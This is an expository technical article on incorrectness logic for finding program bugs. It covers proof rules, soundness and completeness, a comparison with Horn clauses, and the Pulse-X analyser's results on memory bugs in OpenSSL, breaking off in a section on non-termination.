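The incorrectness triple `[y = 42] x := 42 [ok: x = y]` is false. The state x = 3, y = 3 satisfies the result, but the program always leaves x at 42. An analyser that used Hoare's rule would treat x = 3 as reachable, so on a line such as `if x = 3 then error` it would report an error that can't happen. Floyd's axiom avoids this because its result for the same assignment is x = 42 and y = 42.

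Replacing Hoare's rule has a drawback, because developers often want to start from a bug and work back to an input that causes it. Verbeek and colleagues give the example of the command y := x + 1 with the desired result y = 10. No presumption makes this triple true, because y = 10 includes the state y = 10, x = 0, which the command cannot reach from any starting state. The user would have to ask for y = 10 and x = 9, and would then already know the answer. Their extension of the logic lets the user mark x as irrelevant in the result, and the rules can then produce the presumption x = 9.

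The conjunction rule fails too. In Hoare's logic, if `{P₁} c {Q₁}` and `{P₂} c {Q₂}` are true, so is `{P₁ and P₂} c {Q₁ and Q₂}`. Bruni and Gori set the failure of the corresponding incorrectness rule as an exercise, and a very short program settles it. Both of these triples are true:

```
[x = 1]  x := 0  [ok: x = 0]
[x = 2]  x := 0  [ok: x = 0]
```

Combining the two triples would give a triple with the presumption "x = 1 and x = 2". No state satisfies that presumption, so the new triple would be false, because it requires a starting state from which the program reaches x = 0. Combining triples can also fail when some state satisfies both presumptions. Let c be `if x < 3 then x := 0`. It can reach both 0 and 3 from "x = 1 or x = 3", and also from "x = 2 or x = 3". Only x = 3 satisfies both presumptions, and from there c reaches only 3. The combined presumption excludes x = 1 and x = 2,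 the starting states that the two triples relied on to reach 0.

Incorrectness logic has a rule for "or". If `[P₁] c [Q₁]` and `[P₂] c [Q₂]` are true, so is `[P₁ or P₂] c [Q₁ or Q₂]`, because every state in `Q₁` or `Q₂` can still be reached from the same starting state.

### Deriving an error at x = 242

Bruni and Gori use a loop that counts upwards to show the backwards variant rule in action. With an assignment in front of it, the program is:

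```
x := 0;
(x := x + 1)⋆;
if x = 242 then error()
```

The loop may stop after any number of rounds, and the error occurs only if it stops after exactly 242. The whole proof is as follows:

1. Apply Floyd's axiom to the first line. The result is that there is an old value x′ and that x = 0. The part about x′ adds nothing, so `[true] x := 0 [ok: x = 0]`.
2. Let P(n) be the condition x = n. Floyd's axiom gives `[x = n] x := x + 1 [ok: ∃x′. x′ = n and x = x′ + 1]`, and the result simplifies to x = n + 1, which is P(n+1). This works for every n ≥ 0.
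3. Step 2 is the premise of the backwards variant rule. The rule gives `[x = 0] (x := x + 1)⋆ [ok: ∃n ≥ 0. x = n]`, so the loop can reach every whole number from 0 up.
4. Since x = 242 implies that there is such an n, the consequence rule shrinks the result to `[x = 0] (x := x + 1)⋆ [ok: x = 242]`.
5. The branch of the `if` that contains the error is the sequence (x = 242)?; error(). The axioms for tests and errors give `[x = 242] (x = 242)? [ok: x = 242]` and `[x = 242] error() [er: x = 242]`, and the sequence rule joins them.
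6. The choice rule extends this to the complete `if`, without looking at the branch where x is not 242. So `[x = 242] if x = 242 then error() [er: x = 242]`.
7. Two more uses of the sequence rule join steps 1, 4 and 6 into `[true] x := 0; (x := x + 1)⋆; if x = 242 then error() [er: x = 242]`.

The last line means that the program can fail with x equal to 242.

An over-approximate analysis that keeps only intervals would also raise an alarm here, since it would compute x ≥ 0 after the loop. It would raise the same alarm if the loop added 2 each time and the guard were x = 243, although that program can't fail. In incorrectness logic, P(n) would then be x = 2n, and the loop's result would be that x is twice some whole number. Since 243 is odd, step 4 would not be possible, and there would be no bug report.

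Unrolling alone could also prove the original bug, but it would take 242 rounds, and a tool that gives up after 100 would miss it. The backwards variant rule covers any distance in one step if someone supplies P(n). Finding P(n) is easy for loops that count upwards, but not in general. In 2023, Le listed finding backwards variants automatically as an open problem. A 2026 paper on Horn clauses describes an approach in which a solver that has derived one step of a loop, from round k to round k + 1, would check whether the same step works for every n, but it leaves experiments to future work.

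### Forgetting paths

Step 4 of the proof discarded infinitely many reachable states and kept one. Deliberately discarding states like this is probably the most useful technique the logic offers to people who build analysers.

After a program has branched a few times, an analyser's description of the state is a long disjunction with one disjunct for each path, such as "x = 1 and y = 0, or x = 5 and y = 2, or x = 9 and y = 0". The triple `[P] c [Q₁ or Q₂]` is true exactly when `[P] c [Q₁]` and `[P] c [Q₂]` are both true, so an analyser that has derived the first triple may drop Q₂ and continue with Q₁. This is an instance of the consequence rule, because Q₁ implies "Q₁ or Q₂".

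Dropping a disjunct would be unsound in Hoare's logic, because Q₂ might contain the only bad state, and leaving it out could make a faulty program appear safe. When the description grows too long, a verifier has to merge the disjuncts into something coarser instead. The interval analysis did this when it turned −7 and 7 into the whole range between them, which caused the false alarm.

Dropping disjuncts can greatly reduce an analyser's work. If an analyser keeps at most 20 disjuncts, each `if` can split them into at most 40, which the analyser then cuts back to 20. The thirty `if` statements that give symbolic execution more than a billion paths would give this analyser at most 1,200 cases. The analyser may well drop the path that contains the bug, but dropping paths never causes a false report. Verbeek and colleagues quote O'Hearn's view that this freedom to skip paths can help a reasoning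 tool scale.

Incorrectness logic lets an analysis drop paths, but not the conditions along a path. Dropping a conjunct, like the forgotten y = 2x in the symbolic execution example, enlarges the result and can bring in unreachable states. On a slide that Bruni and Gori reproduce, O'Hearn says that in incorrectness reasoning you must remember information along a path, "but you get to forget some of the paths". Correctness reasoning can forget information along a path but must cover every path. RacerD departs from the rule for incorrectness reasoning when it ignores the condition in `if (debug)`, so its theorem needs the assumption about coin tosses.

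### Soundness and completeness

O'Hearn proved that the logic is sound, meaning that every triple its rules can derive is true. For an analyser that follows the rules, this guarantees that the bugs it reports are true positives. The proof checks the rules one at a time. For the sequence rule, take any state s″ in Q. The triple for c₂ guarantees that c₂ can reach s″ from some state s′ in R, and the triple for c₁ guarantees that c₁ can reach s′ from some state s in P. Running c₁ and then c₂ from s can therefore reach s″. The arguments for the other rules are about the same length.

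O'Hearn also proved completeness: every true triple has a proof, as long as its conditions depend on only finitely many variables. The hard case is the loop, where the completeness proof has to supply a suitable backwards variant for any true triple `[P] c⋆ [ok: Q]`. O'Hearn takes P(n) to be the set of states reachable from P after n iterations of c. This always works, but it doesn't help anyone find a variant in practice, because describing that set is the same problem as describing what the loop can reach.

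The backwards variant rule may not need to be a separate rule. *Relative Completeness of Incorrectness Separation Logic* (2025) derives it from simpler rules in a version of the logic for programs that use memory. The zero-rounds rule gives P(0), one sequencing and unrolling step leads from P(n) to P(n+1), and an infinitely long disjunction combines all the results. This derivation requires a logic that allows infinitely long formulas.

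Completeness is consistent with Turing's theorem, which rules out an algorithm that always determines whether a program can fail. Every reachable error has a proof, but a search through all proofs never stops if the program has no reachable error. A search through inputs has the same limit.

For this theorem, O'Hearn also assumes an oracle that decides every implication the consequence rule depends on, such as "x = 242 implies that x is a non-negative whole number". That example is easy, but no algorithm can decide every implication about whole numbers, let alone about arbitrary sets of states.

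Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a triple can mean much more than that one error is reachable. The triple `[true] c [ok: x ≥ 0]` means that c can produce every whole number from 0 up. Running c can confirm that it produces a particular number, such as 17, but can't confirm all of them, and no algorithm can confirm every true triple of this form. O'Hearn describes his theorem as establishing a sense in which "no proof rules for programs are missing". If someone can't prove a true triple, the difficulty lies in reasoning about numbers and states or in finding the proof, rather than in a gap in the rules.

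### Refuting a claim of correctness

Incorrectness triples and Hoare triples can contradict each other, and O'Hearn states two principles about this. One is the principle of agreement, which states that if `[P′] c [Q′]` and `{P} c {Q}` both hold, and P′ implies P, then Q′ implies Q. This is true because, for any state s′ in Q′, the incorrectness triple guarantees that there is a state s in P′ from which c can reach s′. Since P′ implies P, s also satisfies P, so the Hoare triple guarantees that s′ satisfies Q.

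By the principle of denial, if `[P′] c [Q′]` is true and P′ implies P, but some state in Q′ lies outside Q, then `{P} c {Q}` is false. If it were true, every state in Q′ would also be in Q by the principle of agreement.

Let c be the absolute-value program again, and suppose that the inputs −7, 0 and 7 must all give a result greater than 0. The Hoare triple for this specification is `{x = −7 or x = 0 or x = 7} c {x > 0}`. The branch for non-negative numbers gives `[x = 0] c [ok: x = 0]`. The presumption x = 0 implies the precondition, but the result x = 0 does not imply x > 0, so the specification is false. A failed attempt to prove the Hoare triple would not have shown whether the specification was false.

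Completeness means that the method can refute every false Hoare triple whose conditions depend on finitely many variables. If `{P} c {Q}` is false, some run that starts in P ends outside Q. Let the result be all the final states outside Q that c can reach from P. The incorrectness triple with that result is true, so it has a proof, and by the principle of denial the proof refutes the Hoare triple. Dardinier and Müller have since built a single logic for both proving and disproving triples.

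### The Horn clause objection

The close relationship between the two kinds of triple raises the question of whether bug finding needs its own logic. In *Symbolic Execution of Constrained Horn Clauses*, Weiser, Esen and Rümmer (2026) argue that the same description of a program can be used both to prove it correct and to find bugs, and that only the reasoning applied to it has to change.

A constrained Horn clause is a formula of the form "if these facts hold, and these numbers satisfy this constraint, then this other fact holds". Many verifiers translate programs into such clauses and pass them to a general-purpose solver. For the counting program, let q(x) mean that the loop can be in a state with the value x:

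```
q(0)
q(x + 1)    if q(x)
false       if q(x) and x = 242
```

The definition of a Hoare triple is already in this form. The definition of an incorrectness triple generally is not, because it contains "there is an s", which existing solvers for these clauses can't handle. Weiser and colleagues mention an exception for code they call injective, but their formula for it describes determinism, where each starting state leads to at most one final state. The exception requires each final state to come from at most one starting state. For example, the command x := 42 is deterministic, but it erases the old value of x, so one final state has infinitely many possible starting states.

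The clauses already express exactly what the program does, so the same translation can be used to prove the program either safe or faulty. To prove it safe, a solver looks for a model, which is a meaning for q that makes all the clauses true. To prove it faulty, a solver derives new facts from the clauses until it reaches a contradiction. Here it can derive q(0), q(1), q(2), and so on up to q(242), and then `false`.

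If the guard were x = −1 instead, the program would be safe, and taking q(x) to mean x ≥ 0 would make all three clauses true. Deriving facts one at a time would then go on forever without reaching a contradiction.

Weiser and colleagues also prove how the derivations relate to O'Hearn's logic. Suppose a solver starts from the fact that the program can reach every state satisfying φ. It can validly conclude that the program can reach every state satisfying ψ after a statement S exactly when `[φ] S [ψ]` is a true incorrectness triple. Any derivation of this kind therefore translates directly into a proof in incorrectness logic. The facts can contain symbols instead of particular numbers, so a translated proof can cover many failing runs at once.

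Their experiments support the idea that the style of search matters. They added a basic forward search to the solver Eldarica and compared it with the solver's standard engine, which starts from an over-approximation and refines it whenever a suspected failure turns out not to be real. Across the nine categories of benchmark problems, the forward search was nearly as good at showing that something is wrong, finding 2,703 contradictions compared with the standard engine's 2,866. It was much worse at showing that nothing is wrong, finding only 2,564 models compared with 4,744.

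The same figures suggest that finding real bugs doesn't require under-approximation from the start. The standard engine begins with an over-approximation, but it still found slightly more contradictions because it checks each suspected failure before accepting it. However, these are competition problems with a limit of three minutes each, and the forward search had no clever way to choose its next step. The comparison doesn't show how either method would perform on millions of lines of code that change every day.

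The objection seems right about the encoding. Horn clauses could already describe every program behaviour that incorrectness logic can, and someone with a good solver can find real bugs without writing an incorrectness triple. The objection is weaker against the triples themselves, because the condition Weiser and colleagues arrive at for a valid step of their forward search is the definition of an incorrectness triple. They also adapt the backwards variant rule from O'Hearn's logic into a rule for Horn clauses.

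The logic's main value is therefore as a standard for people who design analysers. By this standard, a tool may skip a branch, stop a loop early or discard half its disjuncts, but it must keep every condition on the paths it retains. A triple also conveniently records how a procedure can fail, so a tool can reuse it wherever the procedure is called, although Horn clauses can represent procedure calls too. A large practical limitation is that the plain logic's states contain only variables, so using it on C programs requires combining it with separation logic, which describes memory.

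## Pulse-X: memory errors in OpenSSL

Many of the worst bugs in C programs involve memory, which plain incorrectness logic does not cover. Raad (2023) notes in *Incorrectness Logic for Scalable Bug Detection* that the logic's reasoning is also global, so a proof about one procedure must account for the rest of the program's state. Incorrectness separation logic, introduced in 2020, removes both limitations.

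Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) used incorrectness logic to build Pulse-X, an analyser for C and C++, which they described in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*. They wanted to know whether the logic could help people build new bug finders or could only explain existing ones. They tested Pulse-X mainly on OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypting internet traffic.

### How separation logic describes memory

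A C program gets memory by calling `malloc`, which returns the address of a new block, or a special address called null if the request fails. The program gives the block back by calling `free`. A null dereference is an attempt to read or write at the null address, which normally crashes the program. A memory leak occurs when the program loses the address of a block before freeing it, so nothing can reuse that memory while the program runs. In a use after free, the program keeps using a block it has already freed, and may overwrite data that now belongs to something else.

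Separation logic, which O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed around 2001 for correctness proofs, describes memory with a few basic assertions. The points-to assertion `x ↦ v` means that memory consists of exactly one cell, at address x, containing v. `x ↦ –` leaves the cell's contents unspecified, and `emp` describes empty memory. The assertion `P * Q` means that memory splits into two parts that share no cells, one satisfying P and the other satisfying Q.

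The star in `x ↦ 1 * y ↦ –` means that x and y are different addresses, so writing 5 to address x can't change the value at y. If we knew only that x contains 1 and y contains 1 or 2, x and y could be the same address, and the write would then change the value at y too.

The frame rule applies this idea to whole pieces of code:

```
from   {P} c {Q}
infer  {P * R} c {Q * R}      if c changes no variable in R
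```

A proof about a procedure then needs to mention only the memory the procedure uses. An analyser can reuse the proof at every call by applying the frame rule, which adds the caller's other memory to both sides of the triple.

### Why the logic must remember freed memory

In separation logic, the obvious triple for freeing a cell is `{x ↦ –} free(x) {emp}`. The corresponding incorrectness triple also looks right, since a program can reach an empty memory by freeing the only cell it had. But the frame rule turns it into a false triple, as *Relative Completeness of Incorrectness Separation Logic* demonstrates by taking R to be `x ↦ –`:

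```
from   [x ↦ –] free(x) [ok: emp]
infer  [x ↦ – * x ↦ –] free(x) [ok: emp * x ↦ –]
```

No memory satisfies the new presumption, because the cell at x can't be in both parts. But many states satisfy the new result, which describes a memory whose only cell is at x. The triple is false because it requires each of those states to be reachable from a starting state that can't exist. The same inference is harmless in a correctness proof, because a Hoare triple with an impossible precondition is true whatever its postcondition.

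Incorrectness separation logic solves the problem by keeping a record of the freed cell. The assertion `x ↛` means that there is a cell at x and the program has freed it. The axiom becomes `[x ↦ –] free(x) [ok: x ↛]`. Framing `x ↦ –` back in now gives the result `x ↛ * x ↦ –`, which is impossible because both assertions describe the same cell. An incorrectness triple with an impossible result is true because there are no final states to reach. The frame rule is therefore safe again.

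An analyser needs the same record to detect a use after free. The logic has three basic triples for writing a value v to address x:

```
[x ↦ –]      write v to x   [ok: x ↦ v]
[x ↛]        write v to x   [er: x ↛]
[x = null]   write v to x   [er: x = null]
```

The first is slightly simplified, since the full axiom names the old contents of the cell.

What a command can do also depends on which variables hold the same address. If the memory is `y ↦ 3` and the program calls `free(x)`, the call succeeds when x = y and fails when x is some other address. *Relative Completeness of Incorrectness Separation Logic* splits descriptions into such cases to prove that the rules are complete.

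### Inferring a presumption

Infer, the platform on which Facebook built RacerD, originally used separation logic to try to prove that procedures were safe. When it couldn't find a proof, heuristics decided whether to report the failure. According to Le and colleagues, Infer's developers had refined these heuristics with feedback from programmers, but had no theory of why the heuristics worked. Pulse-X keeps biabduction, Infer's method of computing summaries, but replaces the underlying logic.

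At each step of the analysis, there is a description P of the current memory, and the next command has a summary with its own presumption A. Biabduction looks for two unknowns. The missing part M is memory that the command needs but P doesn't mention. The frame F is memory that P mentions but the command doesn't touch. In Pulse-X they have to satisfy

```
A * F  ⇒  P * M
```

The frame rule adds F to both sides of the command's triple, and the consequence rule then weakens the presumption to P * M. Infer uses the opposite implication, because the consequence rule is reversed in correctness proofs. The analyser adds M to the presumption of the whole procedure and carries F forward to the next command.

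The following code adapts an example from Le and colleagues. In C, `*y` means the contents of the cell at address `y` and is unrelated to the star of separation logic.

```
void set(int **y, int v) {
    int *z = *y;
    *z = v;
}

void foo() {
    int **x = malloc(sizeof(*x));
    if (x == NULL) return;
    *x = NULL;
    set(x, 1);
}
```

Pulse-X analyses `set` before `foo`, because `foo` calls it:

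1. Start `set` with no assumptions about memory beyond its parameters.
2. The first line reads the cell at y, which requires `y ↦ w` for some w. The description has no such cell, so the missing part is `y ↦ w`. Add it to the presumption of `set`, and record that z is now w.
3. The second line writes to address w. One possibility is that w is null, which causes an error. This gives the summary `[y ↦ w and w = null] set(y, v) [er: y ↦ w and w = null]`.
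4. The other possibilities give four more summaries. There is an error if y is null, if the program has already freed the cell at y, or if it has freed the cell at w. If both cells are in use, `set` finishes normally.
5. In `foo`, follow the path on which `malloc` succeeds. Before the call to `set`, the memory is `x ↦ null`. Of the five summaries, only the one from step 3 fits.
6. The memory that this summary needs is already there, so nothing is missing and the presumption of `foo` stays empty. The summary of `foo` is `[emp] foo() [er: ∃a. a ↦ null]`.

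The analysis can therefore start with any procedure, even if the program has no `main` yet. This suits code review, where an analyser has to examine a small change without first going through millions of lines of code.

Pulse-X unrolls each loop a limited number of times and keeps a limited number of disjuncts, so it doesn't need the invariants that the original biabduction analysis had to guess. Le and colleagues call this "simple-minded in the extreme" and were pleasantly surprised by the results. They proved that if the idealised algorithm starts from true summaries, every summary it computes is a true triple. The method finds only errors that a finite run reaches. Raad, Vanegue and O'Hearn later extended a related analyser to programs that never stop (*Non-termination Proving at Scale*, 2024).

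### Manifest and latent errors

A true error triple isn't always worth reporting. Consider the procedure `deref(x) { *x = 10; }`, for which Pulse-X computes the triple

```
[x = null]  deref(x)  [er: x = null]
```

The procedure crashes if x is null, but its author may have intended callers to pass only valid addresses. A tool that reported every such triple would flag nearly every procedure that uses a pointer.

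Le and colleagues therefore distinguish between manifest errors, which a procedure can produce no matter how it is called, and latent errors, which occur only if the caller meets some condition. The error in `deref` is latent. If another procedure can call `deref(NULL)` no matter how it is called itself, that procedure has a manifest error. Pulse-X does not report the latent error, but it keeps its summary of `deref`, which it needs to find the manifest error.

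For a true triple `[P] c [er: Q]`, the definition of a manifest error is:

```
for all s, there is an s′ such that T_er(s, s′)
and s′ satisfies Q * true
```

Here T_er relates starting states to the states in which c can stop with an error, and `* true` allows for other memory that c doesn't touch. An incorrectness triple only requires that each state in the result be reachable from some starting state, but a manifest error must be possible from every starting state, though it needn't happen on every run. A crash when `malloc` fails can be manifest, because the caller can't control whether `malloc` fails.

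Checking every starting state directly isn't feasible, so Le and colleagues proved that four simpler conditions are enough:

- The presumption places no demands on the caller. In practice, it may mention that parameters and global variables exist, but it can't restrict their contents.
- At least one state satisfies the result.
- The result doesn't require `malloc` to return one particular address.
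- Whatever values the caller supplies and whatever addresses `malloc` returns, the remaining conditions in the result can still hold.

An empty presumption isn't enough because the result of an incorrectness triple can contain a condition that the error depends on. For `if (x == 7) error()`, the triple `[true] c [er: x = 7]` is true, but the error happens only if x is 7, so the fourth condition excludes this case. Similarly, `z = malloc(); if (z == x) error()` fails only if the new block has the address in x, which is impossible if that address is already in use.

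These conditions exclude some bugs that programmers would want to know about. Suppose a procedure frees x and then writes to it. If x was already free when the procedure started, the program fails at the free and never reaches the write, so the error at the write isn't strictly manifest. Le and colleagues added a relaxed criterion under which the presumption may require that memory is in use, but not that the program has already freed it. Pulse-X reports the write under this criterion.

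The theorem that justifies the reports is the True Positives Property. If a procedure f in a complete program has a manifest error, then either f is dead code or some run starting from `main` ends in an error. This holds because a manifest error is possible from every state, including any state in which a run reaches f.

Dead code here has to mean code that no run reaches, which isn't always obvious from the source. If the only call to f comes after `if (debug)`, and `debug` is always false, the theorem allows f to have a manifest error that no user can trigger. Pulse-X keeps the conditions inside the procedures it analyses, unlike RacerD, whose theorem assumes either branch can be taken. But a report about f can't account for conditions in callers that Pulse-X hasn't seen. Accepting this exception lets Pulse-X give developers a guarantee about a procedure before anyone has written the rest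 of the program.

### Leaks are an exception

Pulse-X reports manifest null dereferences in any function, and all null dereferences it finds in `main`. It also reports every memory leak it finds, whether latent or manifest. Le and colleagues argue that a leak is rarely the caller's fault, even if some callers avoid the path that causes it. Leaks are also hard for users to notice and easy for developers to fix.

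The original version of incorrectness separation logic could not express a memory leak, so Pulse-X uses an extended version that records every cell the program has allocated and not freed. At the end of each procedure, Pulse-X checks whether any of those cells has become unreachable from the program's variables.

One of the leaks was in `www_body`, a 426-line function in a server program that comes with OpenSSL. The function creates two objects, `io` and `ssl_bio`, and calls `BIO_push` to attach the second to the first. At the end it frees `io` and everything attached to it. But if it fails to create `io`, `BIO_push` silently does nothing, and the function never frees `ssl_bio`.

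Le and colleagues proposed freeing `ssl_bio` separately. An OpenSSL maintainer worried that this would free it twice and suggested a different change. Le and colleagues ran Pulse-X on the maintainer's version and found the same leak. They also pointed out that the library counts references to each object, which prevents the double free, and the maintainer accepted their fix. The bug was nearly three years old. An ordinary test would probably have missed it because the tester would have had to make one particular allocation fail.

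### A disputed null pointer

A null dereference in the function `ssl_excert_prepend` shows how summaries combine, and how a developer can mistake a real bug for a false alarm. The relevant lines are:

```
SSL_EXCERT *exc = app_malloc(sizeof(*exc), "prepend cert");
memset(exc, 0, sizeof(*exc));
```

The function `app_malloc` is one of many wrappers around `malloc` in OpenSSL, and `memset` fills a block of memory with a given value, here 0. Pulse-X computed two summaries for `app_malloc`, where `ret` is the address it returns:

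```
[emp]  app_malloc(sz, what)  [ok: ret = null]
[emp]  app_malloc(sz, what)  [ok: ret ↦ –]
```

Both have the label `ok`, because returning null isn't an error in itself. Pulse-X also has a built-in summary for `memset`, which includes the triple `[a = null] memset(a, b, c) [er: a = null]`. The first summary of `app_malloc` supplies the null address that this triple needs, so the sequence rule gives

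```
[emp]  ssl_excert_prepend(pexc)  [er: emp]
```

The presumption is empty and the result doesn't restrict the caller's values, so the error is manifest.

When Le and colleagues reported the bug, a maintainer replied that it was a false positive, because `app_malloc` deliberately stops the program if there is no memory. But OpenSSL had two functions with that name. One called `abort` when memory ran out, and the other, in the test directory, returned null. Pulse-X's error trace, which lists the calls leading to the error, led to the second one. The maintainer then agreed that the bug was genuine.

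They had proposed a null check in `ssl_excert_prepend`, but the maintainer preferred to change the second `app_malloc` so that it also called `abort`. Pulse-X then found no path on which `app_malloc` returned null, so it no longer reported the bug.

The program still stops when memory runs out, but now it does so on purpose. Pulse-X treats `abort` as a sign that the programmer doesn't want a warning, so whether it reports a bug depends partly on a decision about what counts as a failure. Le and colleagues call the bug a denial-of-service vulnerability, but the faulty wrapper was in the test directory, so it may have affected tests more than servers.

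They also had to specify by hand that `CRYPTO_malloc` behaves like `malloc`. OpenSSL's wrappers all rely on `CRYPTO_malloc`, which calls `malloc` through a pointer that the program sets at run time, and Pulse-X couldn't follow that pointer. It inferred the behaviour of the other wrappers automatically.

### Results on an old version

Le and colleagues ran Pulse-X on OpenSSL 1.0.1h, an old version in which Infer had found bugs in 2015. To measure accuracy without relying on their own judgement, they checked which of the reported problems OpenSSL's developers had since fixed. They also ran a current version of Infer on the same code for comparison. Pulse-X analysed 8,658 procedures in 4 minutes of processor time.

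| Tool | Kind of report | Reports | Fixed | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse-X | null dereferences | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Pulse-X | memory leaks | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| Pulse-X | all | 26 | 19 | 73% |
| Infer | all | 80 | 39 | 49% |

Developers had fixed every null dereference that passed the manifest test or its relaxed version. All seven unfixed reports were leaks, and Pulse-X doesn't apply the test to leaks. Four of the seven were in procedures that OpenSSL had since removed, so nobody can tell whether developers would have fixed them. Without those four, the overall fix rate would be 19 out of 22, or 86%.

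Pulse-X withheld another 280 issues as latent. Le and colleagues inspected them and concluded that most would have looked like false positives to a developer. One was a possible null dereference in `file_ctrl`, whose code was still the same in OpenSSL 3.0.0. Without the manifest test, Pulse-X would have reported 306 issues instead of 26, most of them probably useless.

Infer found 39 bugs that developers went on to fix, and Pulse-X found 19. Eight of these bugs were the same, so the two tools found 50 in total, and Pulse-X missed at least 31. The comparison may favour Infer slightly, because its own reports in 2015 had prompted some of the fixes. Le and colleagues don't claim that Pulse-X is the better tool, but their figures suggest that it wastes less of a developer's time per report.

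They also roughly compare Pulse-X with UC-KLEE, a symbolic execution tool that can also start from individual functions. On a different version of OpenSSL, UC-KLEE had found five real leaks along with 267 false positives, not counting another 269 in one part of the library.

### New bugs and false reports

Le and colleagues next ran Pulse-X on a beta version of OpenSSL 3.0.0, which had 22,979 procedures. Pulse-X took 16 minutes of processor time and produced 30 reports. Le and colleagues thought 15 were real, 5 were unclear and 10 were probably false. They sent patches for the 15 to OpenSSL's maintainers, who agreed that all of them were real bugs. None of the 15 had been fixed before, although Coverity, a commercial analyser, was already running regularly on OpenSSL.

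Of Pulse-X's 30 reports, 15 were confirmed bugs. This is a fairer measure of its accuracy than the maintainers' unanimous agreement, since they saw only reports that had already passed a manual check. Infer made 116 reports on the same code, including 7 of the 15 bugs. Le and colleagues thought more than 40 of Infer's reports looked false and didn't investigate the rest.

A third of Pulse-X's reports were probably false despite the True Positives Property, because the program it analysed didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. All the observed false positives involved functions whose code Pulse-X didn't have. Pulse-X assumes that such a function does nothing except return an arbitrary value and put arbitrary values in any pointers it receives.

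In `ossl_do_ex_data_init`, for example, OpenSSL fetches the address of a global structure and stores a new lock in it. Fetching the address involves three functions from an external threading library. Pulse-X didn't have the code for these functions, so it treated the address as that of an ordinary local cell. The lock then appeared unreachable once the function ended, so Pulse-X reported a leak.

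False positives could also come from arithmetic, because Pulse-X's theorem prover works with rational numbers, whereas real machines use fixed-size integers. The equation 2x = 1 has the rational solution ½, so such a prover could treat a branch as reachable when no integer satisfies its condition. None of the false positives in the experiments had this cause.

There are far too many libraries to describe all the missing functions by hand. Pulse-X could instead suppress every report that involves unknown code. This would have removed all the false positives on OpenSSL, along with 5 of the 15 real bugs. Le and colleagues gave engineers the figures and left the choice to them. Losing a third of the real bugs seems too much for a team that can check 30 reports by hand, but it might be justified if the tool comments automatically on every code change. Either way, the theorem covers the reports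 only as far as the missing functions behave as Pulse-X assumes.

### A real bug that Pulse-X withheld

The manifest test can also hide real bugs. In OpenSSL 1.0.1h, the function `chopup_args` contained this code, slightly shortened here:

```
if (arg->count == 0) {
    arg->count = 20;
    arg->data = OPENSSL_malloc(sizeof(char *) * arg->count);
}
for (i = 0; i < arg->count; i++)
    arg->data[i] = NULL;
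```

If the allocation fails, `arg->data` is null and the loop crashes the program. This can happen only if `arg->count` is 0 when the function starts, so Pulse-X classified the error as latent and didn't report it. But `main` sets `arg.count` to 0 and later calls `chopup_args`, so the crash was possible in the real program. Infer had reported the bug in 2015 and the developers fixed it.

In principle, Pulse-X should have reported the error at the call in `main`, where the latent condition is met. But the call comes after 20 conditional statements and 2 loops, and Pulse-X reached its limit on disjuncts before it got there. Deferring the report and limiting the disjuncts both preserve the true-positive guarantee, but together they produced a false negative.

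Of the 15 bugs that Infer found and developers fixed in 2015, Pulse-X reported four. It also found five of the others but withheld them as latent. Le and colleagues conclude that there may be room to loosen the criterion, if someone can do it without letting in reports that developers would ignore.

### The objection from outcome logic

The manifest test is an addition to incorrectness logic, whose triples don't distinguish manifest errors from latent ones. In *Outcome Logic*, Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva (2023) consider this a weakness of the logic, because a triple can't easily express which conditions are sufficient to trigger a bug, so an analyser needs a separate algorithm to decide what to report. Dreyer had also worked on Pulse-X.

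Their alternative, outcome logic, is a generalisation of Hoare logic. Its triple `⟨P⟩ c ⟨Q⟩` is about sets of states. If every state in a non-empty starting set satisfies P, then the set of all states that c can reach from it must satisfy Q. The new ingredient is the outcome conjunction, written ⊕. A set satisfies `Q₁ ⊕ Q₂` if it is made up of two sets, one satisfying Q₁ and the other Q₂. Each of them must contain at least one state, so both outcomes really happen. For a program that allocates a cell and writes 1 to it without checking for null, the triple is:

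```
⟨true⟩  x := malloc(); write 1 to x
        ⟨(ok: x ↦ 1) ⊕ (er: x = null)⟩
```

An analysis can drop the normal outcome by replacing it with ⊤, which any set satisfies. The triple `⟨true⟩ c ⟨(er: Q) ⊕ ⊤⟩` then means that an error satisfying Q is possible from every starting state. This is the definition of a manifest error, except for how it treats memory that c doesn't touch. For `if (x == 7) error()`, the triple is correctly false, because a program that starts with x = 3 never fails.

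Outcome logic can also describe bugs that incorrectness logic can't. For example, a program that shuffles a list is faulty if it can never produce one of the possible orders, even if every order it does produce is acceptable. Proving that this bug exists requires showing that a good state is unreachable, but incorrectness triples can only show that states are reachable.

A defender of incorrectness logic can reply that Le and colleagues had already linked manifest errors to another known kind of triple, the backwards under-approximate triple, in which every state that satisfies the presumption can reach some state that satisfies the result. The extra algorithm is also modest, since it checks four conditions on a summary Pulse-X has already computed, and Le and colleagues found it fast in practice.

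Zilberstein and colleagues seem right about incorrectness logic. Developers most need a bug report to give a condition that is enough to cause the failure, and incorrectness triples don't provide one. The objection matters less for Pulse-X, because its summaries and the manifest test together do provide one, and because a different logic wouldn't have helped with unknown library code.

### Pulse at Meta

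Pulse-X is a research prototype. Meta develops a closely related analyser called Pulse, which uses a slightly relaxed version of the manifest criterion. According to Le and colleagues, the criterion reduced false positives enough for Meta to turn on null pointer checks in production for codebases with millions of lines. As a result, developers had fixed tens of new bugs during code review by 2022, with a fix rate of over 80%.

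This is encouraging, though "tens" is a small number and several of the people reporting it worked at Meta. The logic also can't be the only reason for the result, since Pulse reports bugs during code review, a practice that had already sharply raised Infer's fix rate.

Pulse also provides the clearest measurement of how dropping paths affects speed and the number of bugs found. O'Hearn describes an experiment on a C++ codebase of hundreds of thousands of lines, in which Pulse unrolled each loop up to five times and had a limit of either 20 or 50 disjuncts. With a limit of 20, it finished 2.75 times faster, used about a third of the processor time, and found 97% of the issues it found with 50. This looks like an excellent tradeoff for code review. But the run with 50 disjuncts was also limited, so the experiment doesn't measure how many bugs like the one in `chopup_args` both runs missed.

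## Pulse Infinite: programs that never stop

Pulse-X finds only errors that a finite run reaches, so it can't detect that a program hangs. Non-termination, or divergence, means that a program can run forever. This is intended in operating systems but is usually a bug elsewhere, and an attacker who can trigger it can disable a server. *Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in OpenSSL's code for modular square roots. The code repeated a calculation until the result was 1, which never happened for certain invalid inputs, so remote connections could get stuck in the loop.

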